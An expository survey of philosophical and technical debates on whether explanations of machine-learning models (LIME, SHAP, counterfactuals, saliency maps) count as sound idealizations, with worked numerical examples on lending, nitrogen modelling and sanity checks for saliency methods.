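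Sullivan and Khalifa think both sides of this disagreement give falsehoods too much credit. In their view, a false assumption makes a calculation easier or a feature more noticeable but adds nothing to understanding. Physicists can use the virial equation to work out that interactions between molecules hardly matter in a thin gas, without assuming that there are none. This calculation also justifies making that assumption in the ideal gas model. If the corrections for interactions had stayed large, the model would have misrepresented the interactions as irrelevant.

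Sullivan and Khalifa also doubt that making something noticeable has value for knowledge in itself, since illusions and prejudices can be just as noticeable as facts. They imagine people who can understand that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only if they picture gas molecules as a society that has banished him. The picture would help them reach a true belief, but it would be odd to call it a contribution to physics.

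Khalifa had earlier defended the opposite view in *Non-Factive Understanding*, which he co-wrote with Doyle and others. The paper gives an example of a false assumption that is harder to dismiss as a convenience. If physicists treat liquid helium as a gas whose particles don't interact, they can predict that it will change into a new phase at 3.3 K. Real helium becomes a superfluid, a liquid with unusual properties, at 2.17 K. The assumption is far from true and the predicted temperature is about 50 percent too high, but the new phase exists. According to the paper, a more accurate description doesn't yield this prediction. Still, the example is stronger evidence that a falsehood can guide research than that it can explain the result, because physicists needed an experiment to tell which part of the prediction was right.

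Potochnik replies to the convenience view by arguing that scientists keep idealized explanations even when they have more accurate ones. She argues that adding the missing detail can hide the pattern a person wants to understand. The constants a and b are different for every gas, and the ideal gas law omits them and so shows a pattern that thin gases share. Her account explains why the law has survived, but so does convenience, and she doesn't claim to have ruled that view out.

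Adrian Currie, another philosopher, has suggested that scientists still say many true things about patterns even when their statements about particular phenomena are false. Potochnik agrees, but insists that a real gas still isn't made of non-interacting points. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether to credit the false assumption itself or the truths it helps people find. Both sides require an explanation to be accurate in some respect, but it can still mislead readers who are asking about a different one.

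### Roads, farms and nitrogen

*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024), a paper that applies these ideas to explanations of AI systems, reports that a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed in this way. To save computation, the modellers treated nitrogen from roads as if it spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. As a result, the model attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms compared with highways. Sullivan reports that the cut-off was later dropped for this reason.

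Suppose a road and a farm each release 100 kilograms of nitrogen, of which 40 land within 5 kilometres and 60 land farther away. The model counts 40 kilograms from the road and all 100 from the farm, so the road's share of the pollution falls from 50 percent to 29 percent. A model that cut off both sources at 5 kilometres would miss 120 of the 200 kilograms instead of 60, but it would be better for dividing the blame because each source would keep its correct share of 50 percent.

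The opposite is true for the total amount of nitrogen, because cutting off only the road leaves out 60 kilograms instead of 120. Either version works for finding how much of the road's nitrogen lands within a kilometre of it.

The Dutch cut-off therefore fails both Strevens's standard and Potochnik's when the question is who causes the pollution. The distance that road nitrogen travels affects the answer, and the falsehood distorts the comparison readers want to make. Since the modellers' aim, on Sullivan's account, was to save computation, the result was misleading but not deceptive in the strict sense. A reader who sees only the final shares is unlikely to notice the error, because the shares still add up to 100 percent. To find it, someone has to compare the two cut-offs or rerun the model with the same limit for both sources.

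## Do explanations of neural networks meet the standards for scientific idealization?

A surrogate for a neural network is a model of another model, so philosophers have asked whether it can be a good idealization, as the ideal gas law is. The question became pressing after the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models when the stakes are high.

### Rudin's objection

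Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black box models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a person who receives a single explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

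Rudin would not be satisfied even if a surrogate's outputs matched the model's perfectly. Her example is models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Both factors are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can imitate such a model fairly well. The surrogate would then attribute a prediction to race, although the model never received that information. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake. It fitted a linear model that included race to the predictions of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

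Rudin instead recommends using models that people can read directly. She reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. She also suggests calling most surrogates "summaries of predictions".

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong assumes that people still need the original model. The two translations of the Breakout network were readable and chose the same move as the network in every position tested. Rudin could accept them as accurate and ask why anyone would keep the network. That is a good question about a loan decision that depends on a dozen numbers, but it has less force for image recognition. Rudin grants that deep networks bring major gains there, although she thinks designers can make even those networks partly interpretable.

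### LIME and the reply from idealization

The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in 2022 to this kind of criticism, which he calls the rationalization objection. Critics argue that a surrogate offers a rationalization instead of understanding because it calculates differently from the network and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher points out that the ideal gas law has both of these faults and people still learn from it.

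His main example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To make its altered copies of an input, LIME removes random parts, for instance by dropping words from an email or greying out patches of a photograph. The weighted sum that it fits to the network's outputs is the g that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the network's output for the altered copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts the copy still contains. The weight π(z) is smaller for copies that are less like the original, so g has to be most accurate near the original. LIME also limits how many parts g can use, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

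Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy. For one post, the words LIME weighted most heavily included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. An engineer could learn from this explanation that the classifier had picked up an accidental pattern in the dataset, even though the classifier does not calculate its answers with the weighted sum of words that LIME uses to explain them.

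According to Sullivan, Fleisher defends LIME as a minimalist idealization, the kind Strevens describes, because it simplifies the network, flags the factors that make a difference and focuses on one causal pattern. The conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* adds that which idealization is suitable depends on the model and audience.

Fleisher's reply shows that a surrogate can differ from the network and still be useful, but not how often LIME finds the right difference-makers. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Sepia tone is a property of the whole image, so LIME can't explain the label by listing patches.

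### Sullivan's framework

Sullivan answers that aiming at an idealization is different from achieving one. Her framework has five parts, which have to fit together:

- The purpose is what the explanation is for, such as understanding a decision or getting it reversed.
- The practice is the type of idealization. She assumes Strevens's minimalist type as a working hypothesis.
- The ideals are the values behind the practice, in this case simplicity and isolating the difference-makers.
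- The rules turn the ideals into tests.
- The user-facing explanation is what the reader finally sees.

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help users decide what to trust, but Sullivan notes that trust can mean different things. Patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it, while other people trust a decision only if they can follow the reasons for it. An explanation that produces the first kind of trust may do little to produce the second.

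Sullivan suggests three possible rules. In the table, b is the network, e is the surrogate, X is the full set of features in an input, and I is the set of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant.

| Rule | Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Map | b(x) = e(x) for all x | The surrogate and the network give the same output for every input |
| Elimination | b(X − Y) = b(X) for all Y ⊂ I | Removing any selection of supposedly irrelevant features leaves the decision unchanged |
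| Prob | P(rule(x)) > t for all x | Another rule, such as map, holds with a probability above the threshold t |

LIME and SHAP, a related method, both fail map. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method reached nearly 85 percent agreement with the network and LIME often scored lower. LIME and SHAP might pass a looser test that combines map with prob. She thinks even a threshold of 0.8 may be too low for causal claims, and that people often want the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one. Probable reasons may be enough for an engineer looking for bugs.

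Sullivan wrote in 2024 that she knew of no experiment that tested elimination. But other researchers had built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal the most important feature. She concluded that both methods probably distort some difference-makers as well.

The map standard is stricter than the one physicists apply to idealizations. The ideal gas law would fail it too, but physicists count the law as a success because they know it works for thin gases. LIME is likewise meant to be accurate only near one input. A fairer version of the map standard would test the surrogate within a stated range, but then someone would have to tell the reader the range.

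### A refusal with two possible reasons

Suppose a lender's network refuses everyone in one postcode and accepts everyone else. In the lender's records of 1,000 past applicants, the 200 who live in that postcode are also the only ones with debts above 50,000. An analyst fits a surrogate model to the records and gets the rule "refuse anyone with debt above 50,000". An applicant from the postcode who owes 60,000 receives the explanation "refused for high debt".

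The surrogate agrees with the network on all 1,000 records, so a high agreement score doesn't show that the two can disagree. The network would refuse an applicant in the postcode with a debt of 10,000, and the surrogate would accept them, but the records contain no such applicant. The surrogate would fail map if the test included every possible applicant.

With elimination, the analyst can test the surrogate without waiting for a suitable applicant. The surrogate treats the postcode as irrelevant, so the analyst changes the postcode, leaves the debt at 60,000 and runs the network again. The network now accepts the applicant, so the surrogate fails the test. The explanation "refused because of the postcode" would pass, because changing the debt doesn't affect the network's decision.

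The applicant may spend years paying off 10,000 only for the network to refuse them again. A regulator who asks whether the lender discriminates by area also gets a wrong answer. The surrogate is still good enough for a manager who wants to know how many of the 1,000 past applicants the network refused.

Elimination doesn't catch explanations that include too much, however. An explanation that cites both debt and postcode passes because it treats neither as irrelevant, and one that lists every feature always passes. Sullivan's ideal is the smallest set of difference-makers, so the analyst also has to test the features that the explanation includes. Changing the debt alone would show that it doesn't belong in the explanation.

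### What does it mean to remove a feature?

Most networks can't run if the postcode is missing, so the analyst has to substitute a value. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, shows how much an explanation depends on this choice.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the network's output for this applicant and its average output. If M is the number of features and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, feature i receives

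φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. In words, SHAP reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order.

For the lender, let 1 stand for refusal and 0 for acceptance. The expected output is 0.2 when no feature is known, because the network refuses 20 percent of applicants. It is 1 when the postcode is known, whether or not the debt is also known. The remaining value is the expected output when only the debt is known.

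Lundberg and Lee define the expected output when only the debt is known as the average output over applicants with the same debt. Those applicants all live in the postcode, so the value is 1. Revealing the debt first raises the expected output by 0.8, and revealing it second adds nothing, so debt receives the average, 0.4. The postcode also receives 0.4.

Lundberg and Lee also allow analysts to simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent. The analyst then combines this applicant's debt with the postcodes of all applicants, and the value is 0.2. In this version of SHAP, debt receives none of the credit for the refusal, rather than half as in the other version, and the postcode receives the full 0.8.

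The same choice can decide the result of elimination. If the analyst draws a replacement postcode from all applicants, the chance of refusal falls from 100 to 20 percent and the false explanation fails. If the analyst draws it only from applicants with similar debts, the replacement is always the same postcode, so the refusal stands and the false explanation passes.

Drawing from all applicants is better for finding out which features the network uses, because it separates features that normally occur together. But it can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The network's output for such an out-of-distribution input may reveal little about how it treats real applicants. Sullivan's formula doesn't specify which kind of removal to use, so an analyst should report the choice along with the result.

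### Advice and reasons

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. For the lender's applicant, it would be "you would have received the loan at a different address". Supporters of the method argue that such a statement can't be false, because it comes from running the network. Sullivan replies that it is still an idealization, because many different changes might reverse a decision and the method has to select the ones that seem relevant.

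Her verdict depends on what the explanation is for. Counterfactuals can help people understand a decision or offer them recourse, meaning steps they could take to get a different result. Recourse has to leave out things that people can't change, even if one of them was the main reason for the decision.

Suppose another lender's network adds one point of risk for every 1,000 of debt, adds 30 points for members of an ethnic minority, and refuses anyone with more than 70 points. A member of the minority with a debt of 45,000 has 75 points. Paying off 5,000 would bring the score down to 70, so that advice is correct. But it omits that the applicant would have had only 45 points without the 30-point penalty. Sullivan accepts this kind of omission if the lender makes clear that it is giving advice and not the reason for the decision.

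Recourse also has to work outside the network. Taking a better-paid job would raise an applicant's income but also reset their years with the same employer, which the network may count against them. To give sound advice, a method needs a causal model of how such features affect one another in real life. Sullivan reports that most recourse methods don't aim for one, and she counts this as a failure. She thinks a method that estimates these causal links with probabilities might succeed.

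### Who decides what an explanation is for?

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) calls the idea of purpose-free explanations the most important misconception in the field. Sullivan likewise asks researchers to begin with the purpose, but the people involved may want different things. The applicant wants a loan, the regulator wants to know about discrimination, and the lender may want fewer complaints. If the lender chooses recourse as the purpose, its explanation can pass every test for that purpose and still be useless to the regulator.

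Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose making an explanation's purpose precise by specifying a decision and valuing the explanation by how much it can improve performance on that decision. In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman gives the example of someone who was denied a loan and is deciding whether to put effort into changing part of the application.

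Suppose paying off debt early costs the applicant 2,000 in fees. An applicant who believes the debt explanation pays the fees and still gets no loan. Without any explanation, the same person might have done nothing and kept the money. By this measure, the explanation is worse for the applicant than no explanation. But the regulator faces a different decision with different consequences, and we can't use this calculation to decide whose decision should count.

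### Explanatory virtues as a rival standard

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from truth when judging explanations and treat usefulness as only one consideration. They take from the philosophy of science a set of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Before comparing virtues, they require an explanation in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal causes of a network's behavior, to meet four conditions. It must be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, give a step-by-step causal chain and make testable predictions.

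The debt surrogate fails these conditions because no causal chain in the network leads from debt to refusal. A LIME explanation also fails them, even when it names the right feature, because its weighted sum leaves out the steps between that feature and the output. The engineer who learned about "Posting" didn't need those steps, so failing these conditions doesn't make an explanation misleading for every purpose.

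We can calculate some of the virtues. Accuracy is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. Suppose the debt rule and the postcode rule both predict each decision with 99 percent confidence. Each then has an accuracy of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ on the 1,000 records. Fruitfulness is the same probability for data that nobody had when they made the explanation. If three people with low debts apply from the postcode and the network refuses them all, the fruitfulness of the postcode rule is 0.99³, or about 0.97, while that of the debt rule is 0.01³, or one in a million.

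Fruitfulness separates the two rules only once such people apply, whereas researchers using elimination can create the missing cases themselves. Another virtue, being hard to vary, fills the gap in elimination. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit increases log(accuracy) − complexity. Take the rule "refuse anyone who lives in the postcode or has a debt above 50,000". Deleting the debt condition makes the rule simpler without changing its accuracy, so the longer rule is not hard to vary. This result depends on how researchers measure complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider an open question.

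Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, set a much weaker standard. They follow constructive empiricism, which requires a theory to fit everything observed but not to be true about what is unobserved. Their surrogate must match every recorded decision, and its maintainers must repair it whenever a new decision contradicts it. By this standard, the debt surrogate would be acceptable until someone with low debt applied from the postcode, because the network's decision would then contradict it.

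Müller and colleagues admit that surrogates with different internal logics can match a network perfectly. They recommend recording more than the network's decisions to narrow the choice. Their own trial used a network that predicts the age group of abalone, a kind of sea snail, and each rule could use only features that LIME had marked as important. This might catch the lender's error, because LIME will mark the postcode as important if it varies the postcode separately from the debt.

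### Could any method pass?

The explanation that the lender's network refuses everyone in one postcode passes the map and elimination standards. It could also meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions if it included an account of how the network's activations carry the postcode information to the output. But this is possible only because the network behaves so simply, and Rudin would ask why the lender doesn't replace the network with that rule, or preferably a fairer one.

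Elimination quickly becomes impractical to test as inputs get larger, because it applies to every combination of supposedly irrelevant features. Testing the features one at a time isn't enough. If a network refuses applicants when either the postcode or the street name identifies the area, changing one of them makes no difference, but changing both does. Twenty such features have more than a million combinations. An analyst can test a sample of these, which gives evidence that the explanation passes but doesn't prove it.

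Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four approaches and find room for improvement in all of them. They are most hopeful about compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. An explanation does well if the proof is short and the guaranteed minimum is close to the network's real accuracy. But nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger networks.

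Sullivan suggests lowering the demands on each method and using several together, as scientists do with multiple-models idealization. For example, one attack designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP. In the lender's case, an analyst who ran SHAP with the independence assumption would see that debt received no credit and have reason to doubt the surrogate. Sullivan points out that researchers would still need a rule for weighing conflicting explanations. She also warns that several explanations at once can confuse users, so the approach may suit only engineers who audit models.

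## Do saliency maps show what the network relies on?

LIME and SHAP work only with a network's inputs and outputs. Many saliency maps are calculated from its weights and activations instead, but this doesn't necessarily make them more faithful. A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image and shows high scores as bright spots. If the bright spots cover a tumour, a doctor will probably conclude that the network based its diagnosis on the tumour. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2017 about when this conclusion is justified.

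### How the maps are computed

The simplest saliency map shows gradients. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the network's output for a class, such as "dog", would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes the gradients of all pixels in one pass by working backwards from the output to the input.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Take the function f(x1, x2) = min(x1 + x2, 1), which a network can compute with a single ReLU unit as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At the input (1, 1), the function is saturated, meaning that the sum, 2, is more than enough to reach the maximum output of 1. A small change in either input therefore leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero. These zeros don't mean that the inputs are irrelevant, because the output would fall to 0 if both inputs were 0.

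Integrated gradients is a method that avoids this problem by starting from a baseline, such as an all-black image, and moving in a straight line to the real input. It averages each gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that the input has moved:

IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) at the point b + α(x − b) dα

Here x is the input, b is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α, so their sum is 2α. Each gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so each receives 0.5. The two values add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at (1, 1) and (0, 0).

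The result depends on the baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) examines what happens when all the inputs are shifted by a constant and the network is adjusted to keep its outputs the same. In the example, adding 1 to both inputs turns (1, 1) into (2, 2), and the adjusted network computes min(x1 + x2 − 2, 1). If the baseline stays at (0, 0), each input receives 1.5 instead of 0.5. Moving the baseline to (1, 1) restores the old values. An analyst has to decide which input counts as "nothing there", and a black image is a poor choice if darkness is itself a clue.

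Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by discarding negative values at each ReLU unit. Consider a network that computes 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − 3·ReLU(x2), again at (1, 1). The ordinary gradients are 2 for x1 and −1 for x2. Guided backpropagation discards the −3, so both inputs receive 2. Raising x2 would lower the output, but a reader might conclude the opposite. The method's maps usually look cleaner than gradient maps, but Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, see no clear sense in which they are better.

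Grad-CAM starts from a late layer of the network, which in an image classifier typically contains many coarse grids of activations. Each grid records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the output with respect to the grid's activations. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. For example, if two grids have weights of 0.5 and −1, a position with activations of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1, and a position with activations of 1 and 2 gets −1.5, which becomes 0. Grad-CAM then stretches the result over the image, so the map shows blurry regions instead of single pixels.

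### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for whether a map depends on the network at all. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the original network learned.

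In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labeled "shirt", and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of these labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. In one example, a network estimated patients' ages from X-rays of their bones. The guided backpropagation map for the trained network was practically indistinguishable from the one for a network with random weights. Both maps traced the bones, so a radiologist could have taken either as evidence that the network relied on the right part of the image.

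Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The program uses no neural network, yet its output looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps. The researchers explain the similarity using a network with one layer of small filters. In this network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLU units are on. The same units are on throughout an evenly coloured area, so all its pixels get the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge stands out even if the filters are random. The map looks like a good explanation because edges also outline the object that a person expects the network to use.

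The case against integrated gradients was weaker. The method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's distance from a baseline. With a black baseline, that distance is the pixel's brightness, so even random gradients produce a noisy copy of the photograph. But the 2018 tests relied partly on maps without plus and minus signs. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that two of the method's inventors showed that it passes the first test if the signs are kept.

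Adebayo and colleagues also corrected their result for guided backpropagation. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that random weights did not affect its maps at all. Randomizing the lower layers, those nearest the image, does distort the maps. The weights of the higher layers still make no difference, and a map of a fully randomized network still looks much like the input image. They consider their overall findings unchanged. The maps' insensitivity to the higher layers is a serious problem for anyone asking why the network chose one class over another, because those layers turn the detected patterns into that choice.

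### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld argue that a method can fail the first test because of the images used. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains one digit on an empty background. A map of a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map of a random network may highlight it too, because the picture contains nothing else to respond to. The two maps will then look alike even if the method represents both networks correctly. Photographs with a single centred object may cause the same problem.

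To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld designed a task in which the trained network should respond to something different. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from half ones. Guided backpropagation produced maps for this network that clearly differed from those for a random network, so the method does respond to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but they suspect that this requirement is too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

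Binder and colleagues object to the way the test measures similarity. A common measure, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of two maps. If both patches have the same average brightness, it equals

(2·cov + C) / (var₁ + var₂ + C)

where var₁ and var₂ are the variances of the two patches, cov is their covariance and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, two identical patches score 1. Two patches of unrelated random noise have an expected covariance of 0, so their score is about 0.005. The test treats low similarity as a success, which means that a method that returned pure noise would do extremely well. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, and this gives them an advantage over smoother maps.

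A network with randomized top layers also keeps much of its original behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights are. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives 50 strong activations and 50 weak ones, each a tenth as large. If the strong ones make a positive contribution in total, the chance that the weak ones contribute at least as much is about 3 percent, by a theorem of Binder and colleagues. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, so randomizing that layer barely changes the output. In all these cases, a faithful map should stay partly the same.

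A second kind of test supports these objections. Researchers cover the parts of an image that a map marks and record how far the network's confidence falls. Binder and colleagues did this with 1,000 photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat gradient maps and integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the network's output among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The randomization test ranks these methods in nearly the opposite order. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test can show whether a map responds to the network's weights, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

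In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. The first averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of an image, which removes much of the noise before the comparison. On one image classifier, this shrank the gap in similarity between the best and worst methods from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explains some of the original differences but apparently not most of them.

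The second repair compares the entropy of the two maps rather than their individual pixels. It sorts each map's values into bins and calculates −Σ p log p, where p is the share of values in each bin. The score is the relative increase in entropy after all the weights are randomized. The idea is that a network with random weights should produce a map with no clear structure. If the trained network's map has half its values in each of two bins, its entropy is log 2. If the randomized network's map spreads evenly over four bins, its entropy is log 4, twice as much, so the score is 1.

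Under this second test, guided backpropagation ranked above gradient maps, contrary to the 2018 result. But the order of the other methods depended on the network and the images. In some settings, Grad-CAM ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistent the tests were when they disturbed the images or the networks. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the entropy version scored between 0.55 and 0.74.

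All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues examined changed at least somewhat when the weights were randomized, so all of them pass if any change counts as passing. This standard is easy to meet, since a map can change a little with the weights and still consist mostly of edges. The later work removes the main reason for preferring gradient maps to guided backpropagation, but it doesn't establish that guided backpropagation is faithful. The arguments about unchanged layers explain why some similarity after randomization is legitimate, but not how much.

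### What integrated gradients and SHAP cannot guarantee

A saliency map may depend on the network and still not answer the reader's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study questions about what would happen if a feature of the input changed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Examples include whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, and whether a hospital's watermark on an X-ray would affect the diagnosis.

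Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it assigns add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the network's output is a sum of functions, one for each feature, the value it assigns to a feature depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, and supporters of these methods often cite them as advantages.

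A complete method can mislead even when there is only one feature. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and we compare two functions. The first is f(x) = x. The second rises as 3x until x reaches 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must assign the feature a value of 1 in both cases. The functions can be distinguished by their gradients at the input, which are 1 and −1, so raising x slightly above 1 increases the first function and decreases the second. Someone who takes the positive value to mean that raising x will increase the output will be right about the first function and wrong about the second.

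The theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range the reader is asking about. It also assumes that the network comes from a family of functions rich enough to include ones that behave in any given way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a family, but linear models do not.

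Suppose a reader uses only the assigned value to decide which of two behaviours the network has near the input. Let p be the reader's worst-case chance of being right when the network has the first behaviour, and q the worst-case chance when it has the second. By the theorem, p + q can't exceed 1. Guessing reaches that limit, since a coin toss gives 0.5 for each and always choosing the first behaviour gives 1 and 0. So no rule for reading the values can guarantee better results than guessing.

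The proof covers the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to interpret than the functions it uses. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested real networks on eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and tested whether each method could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradient maps, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of an image, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method tested was close to guessing.

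The image result is less damaging than it sounds because each feature was a single pixel, and a method could be unreliable for single pixels but useful for the regions a doctor wants to know about. However, the theorem extends to groups of features, so integrated gradients and SHAP still offer no guarantee for regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for much simpler functions in which one group of features is correlated. It also shows that assigning values to whole groups can avoid the problem. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM are outside Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem because their values don't have to add up to a particular total. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is completely reliable for sufficiently small changes.

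Their alternative is to change the feature and run the network again. Suppose we want to test changes of up to 0.05 in one pixel, an output change of 0.01 would matter, and the output never changes faster than the pixel. If the output does move by 0.01 somewhere in this range, it must differ from its original value across at least 0.02 of the 0.05, or 40 percent. Each random trial therefore has at least a 40 percent chance of detecting the effect, and five trials have at least a 1 − 0.6⁵ chance, or about 92 percent. The number of trials needed grows quickly with the number of pixels. For ten pixels that can change together, such as a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for a chance above 90 percent.

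### Deleting what the map marks

Running the network on altered images is also the most common way to score a saliency map. In a deletion test, a program removes patches of the image, starting with the most important ones on the map, and records the network's confidence after each step. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of the image removed. If confidence falls from 1 to 0 in a straight line, the area is 0.5, and if the line reaches 0 halfway through, it is 0.25. A lower score is better because it means the map put the influential patches first. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the most important patches first, so a higher score is better.

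Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, applied these tests to a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, and scored the maps on 116 of the dataset's 1,022 scans. Five of the methods are class-specific, so they can show separately which parts of a scan count toward "malignant" and which count toward "benign".

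In an example with a malignant lesion, all five class-specific methods marked the lesion on their maps, but their average deletion scores over the test scans were quite different. A radiologist who judged the methods by whether they marked the lesion would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

The scores also depended on how the researchers removed a patch. They painted patches black or white, or filled them with the darkest value in the scan. They also used attention masking, which leaves the image unchanged but excludes a patch from attention, the step in which the network, a transformer, combines information from different patches. The table shows the deletion scores for four of the class-specific methods and for a random order of patches. It leaves out GMAR, for which the paper gives two different scores under attention masking.

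| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the maps barely beat a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat the random order, scoring 0.336 against 0.512. Both tests used the same network, scans and maps, so the better result can't mean that the maps had become more faithful.

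The random order's scores help explain the difference. The black patches were darker than anything in the test scans, so the altered scans were out-of-distribution inputs. This apparently made the network's confidence collapse wherever the patches were placed. If the scores track the network's confidence in the correct class, a network whose output didn't depend on its input would average 0.333 across the three classes. The random order already scores 0.355, so a good map could hardly do better.

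A deletion score therefore measures both the map and the method of removal. The same difficulty arises when an analyst has to replace a postcode to calculate SHAP values. Poolpol and colleagues regard attention masking as the most principled choice because it removes a patch without putting anything in its place. But it works only for transformers, and a scan with missing patches may still be unlike anything in the network's training data. The same caution applies to the blurred patches in Binder and colleagues' test. They acknowledge that covering parts of an image makes it partly implausible and that different ways of covering them give different results.

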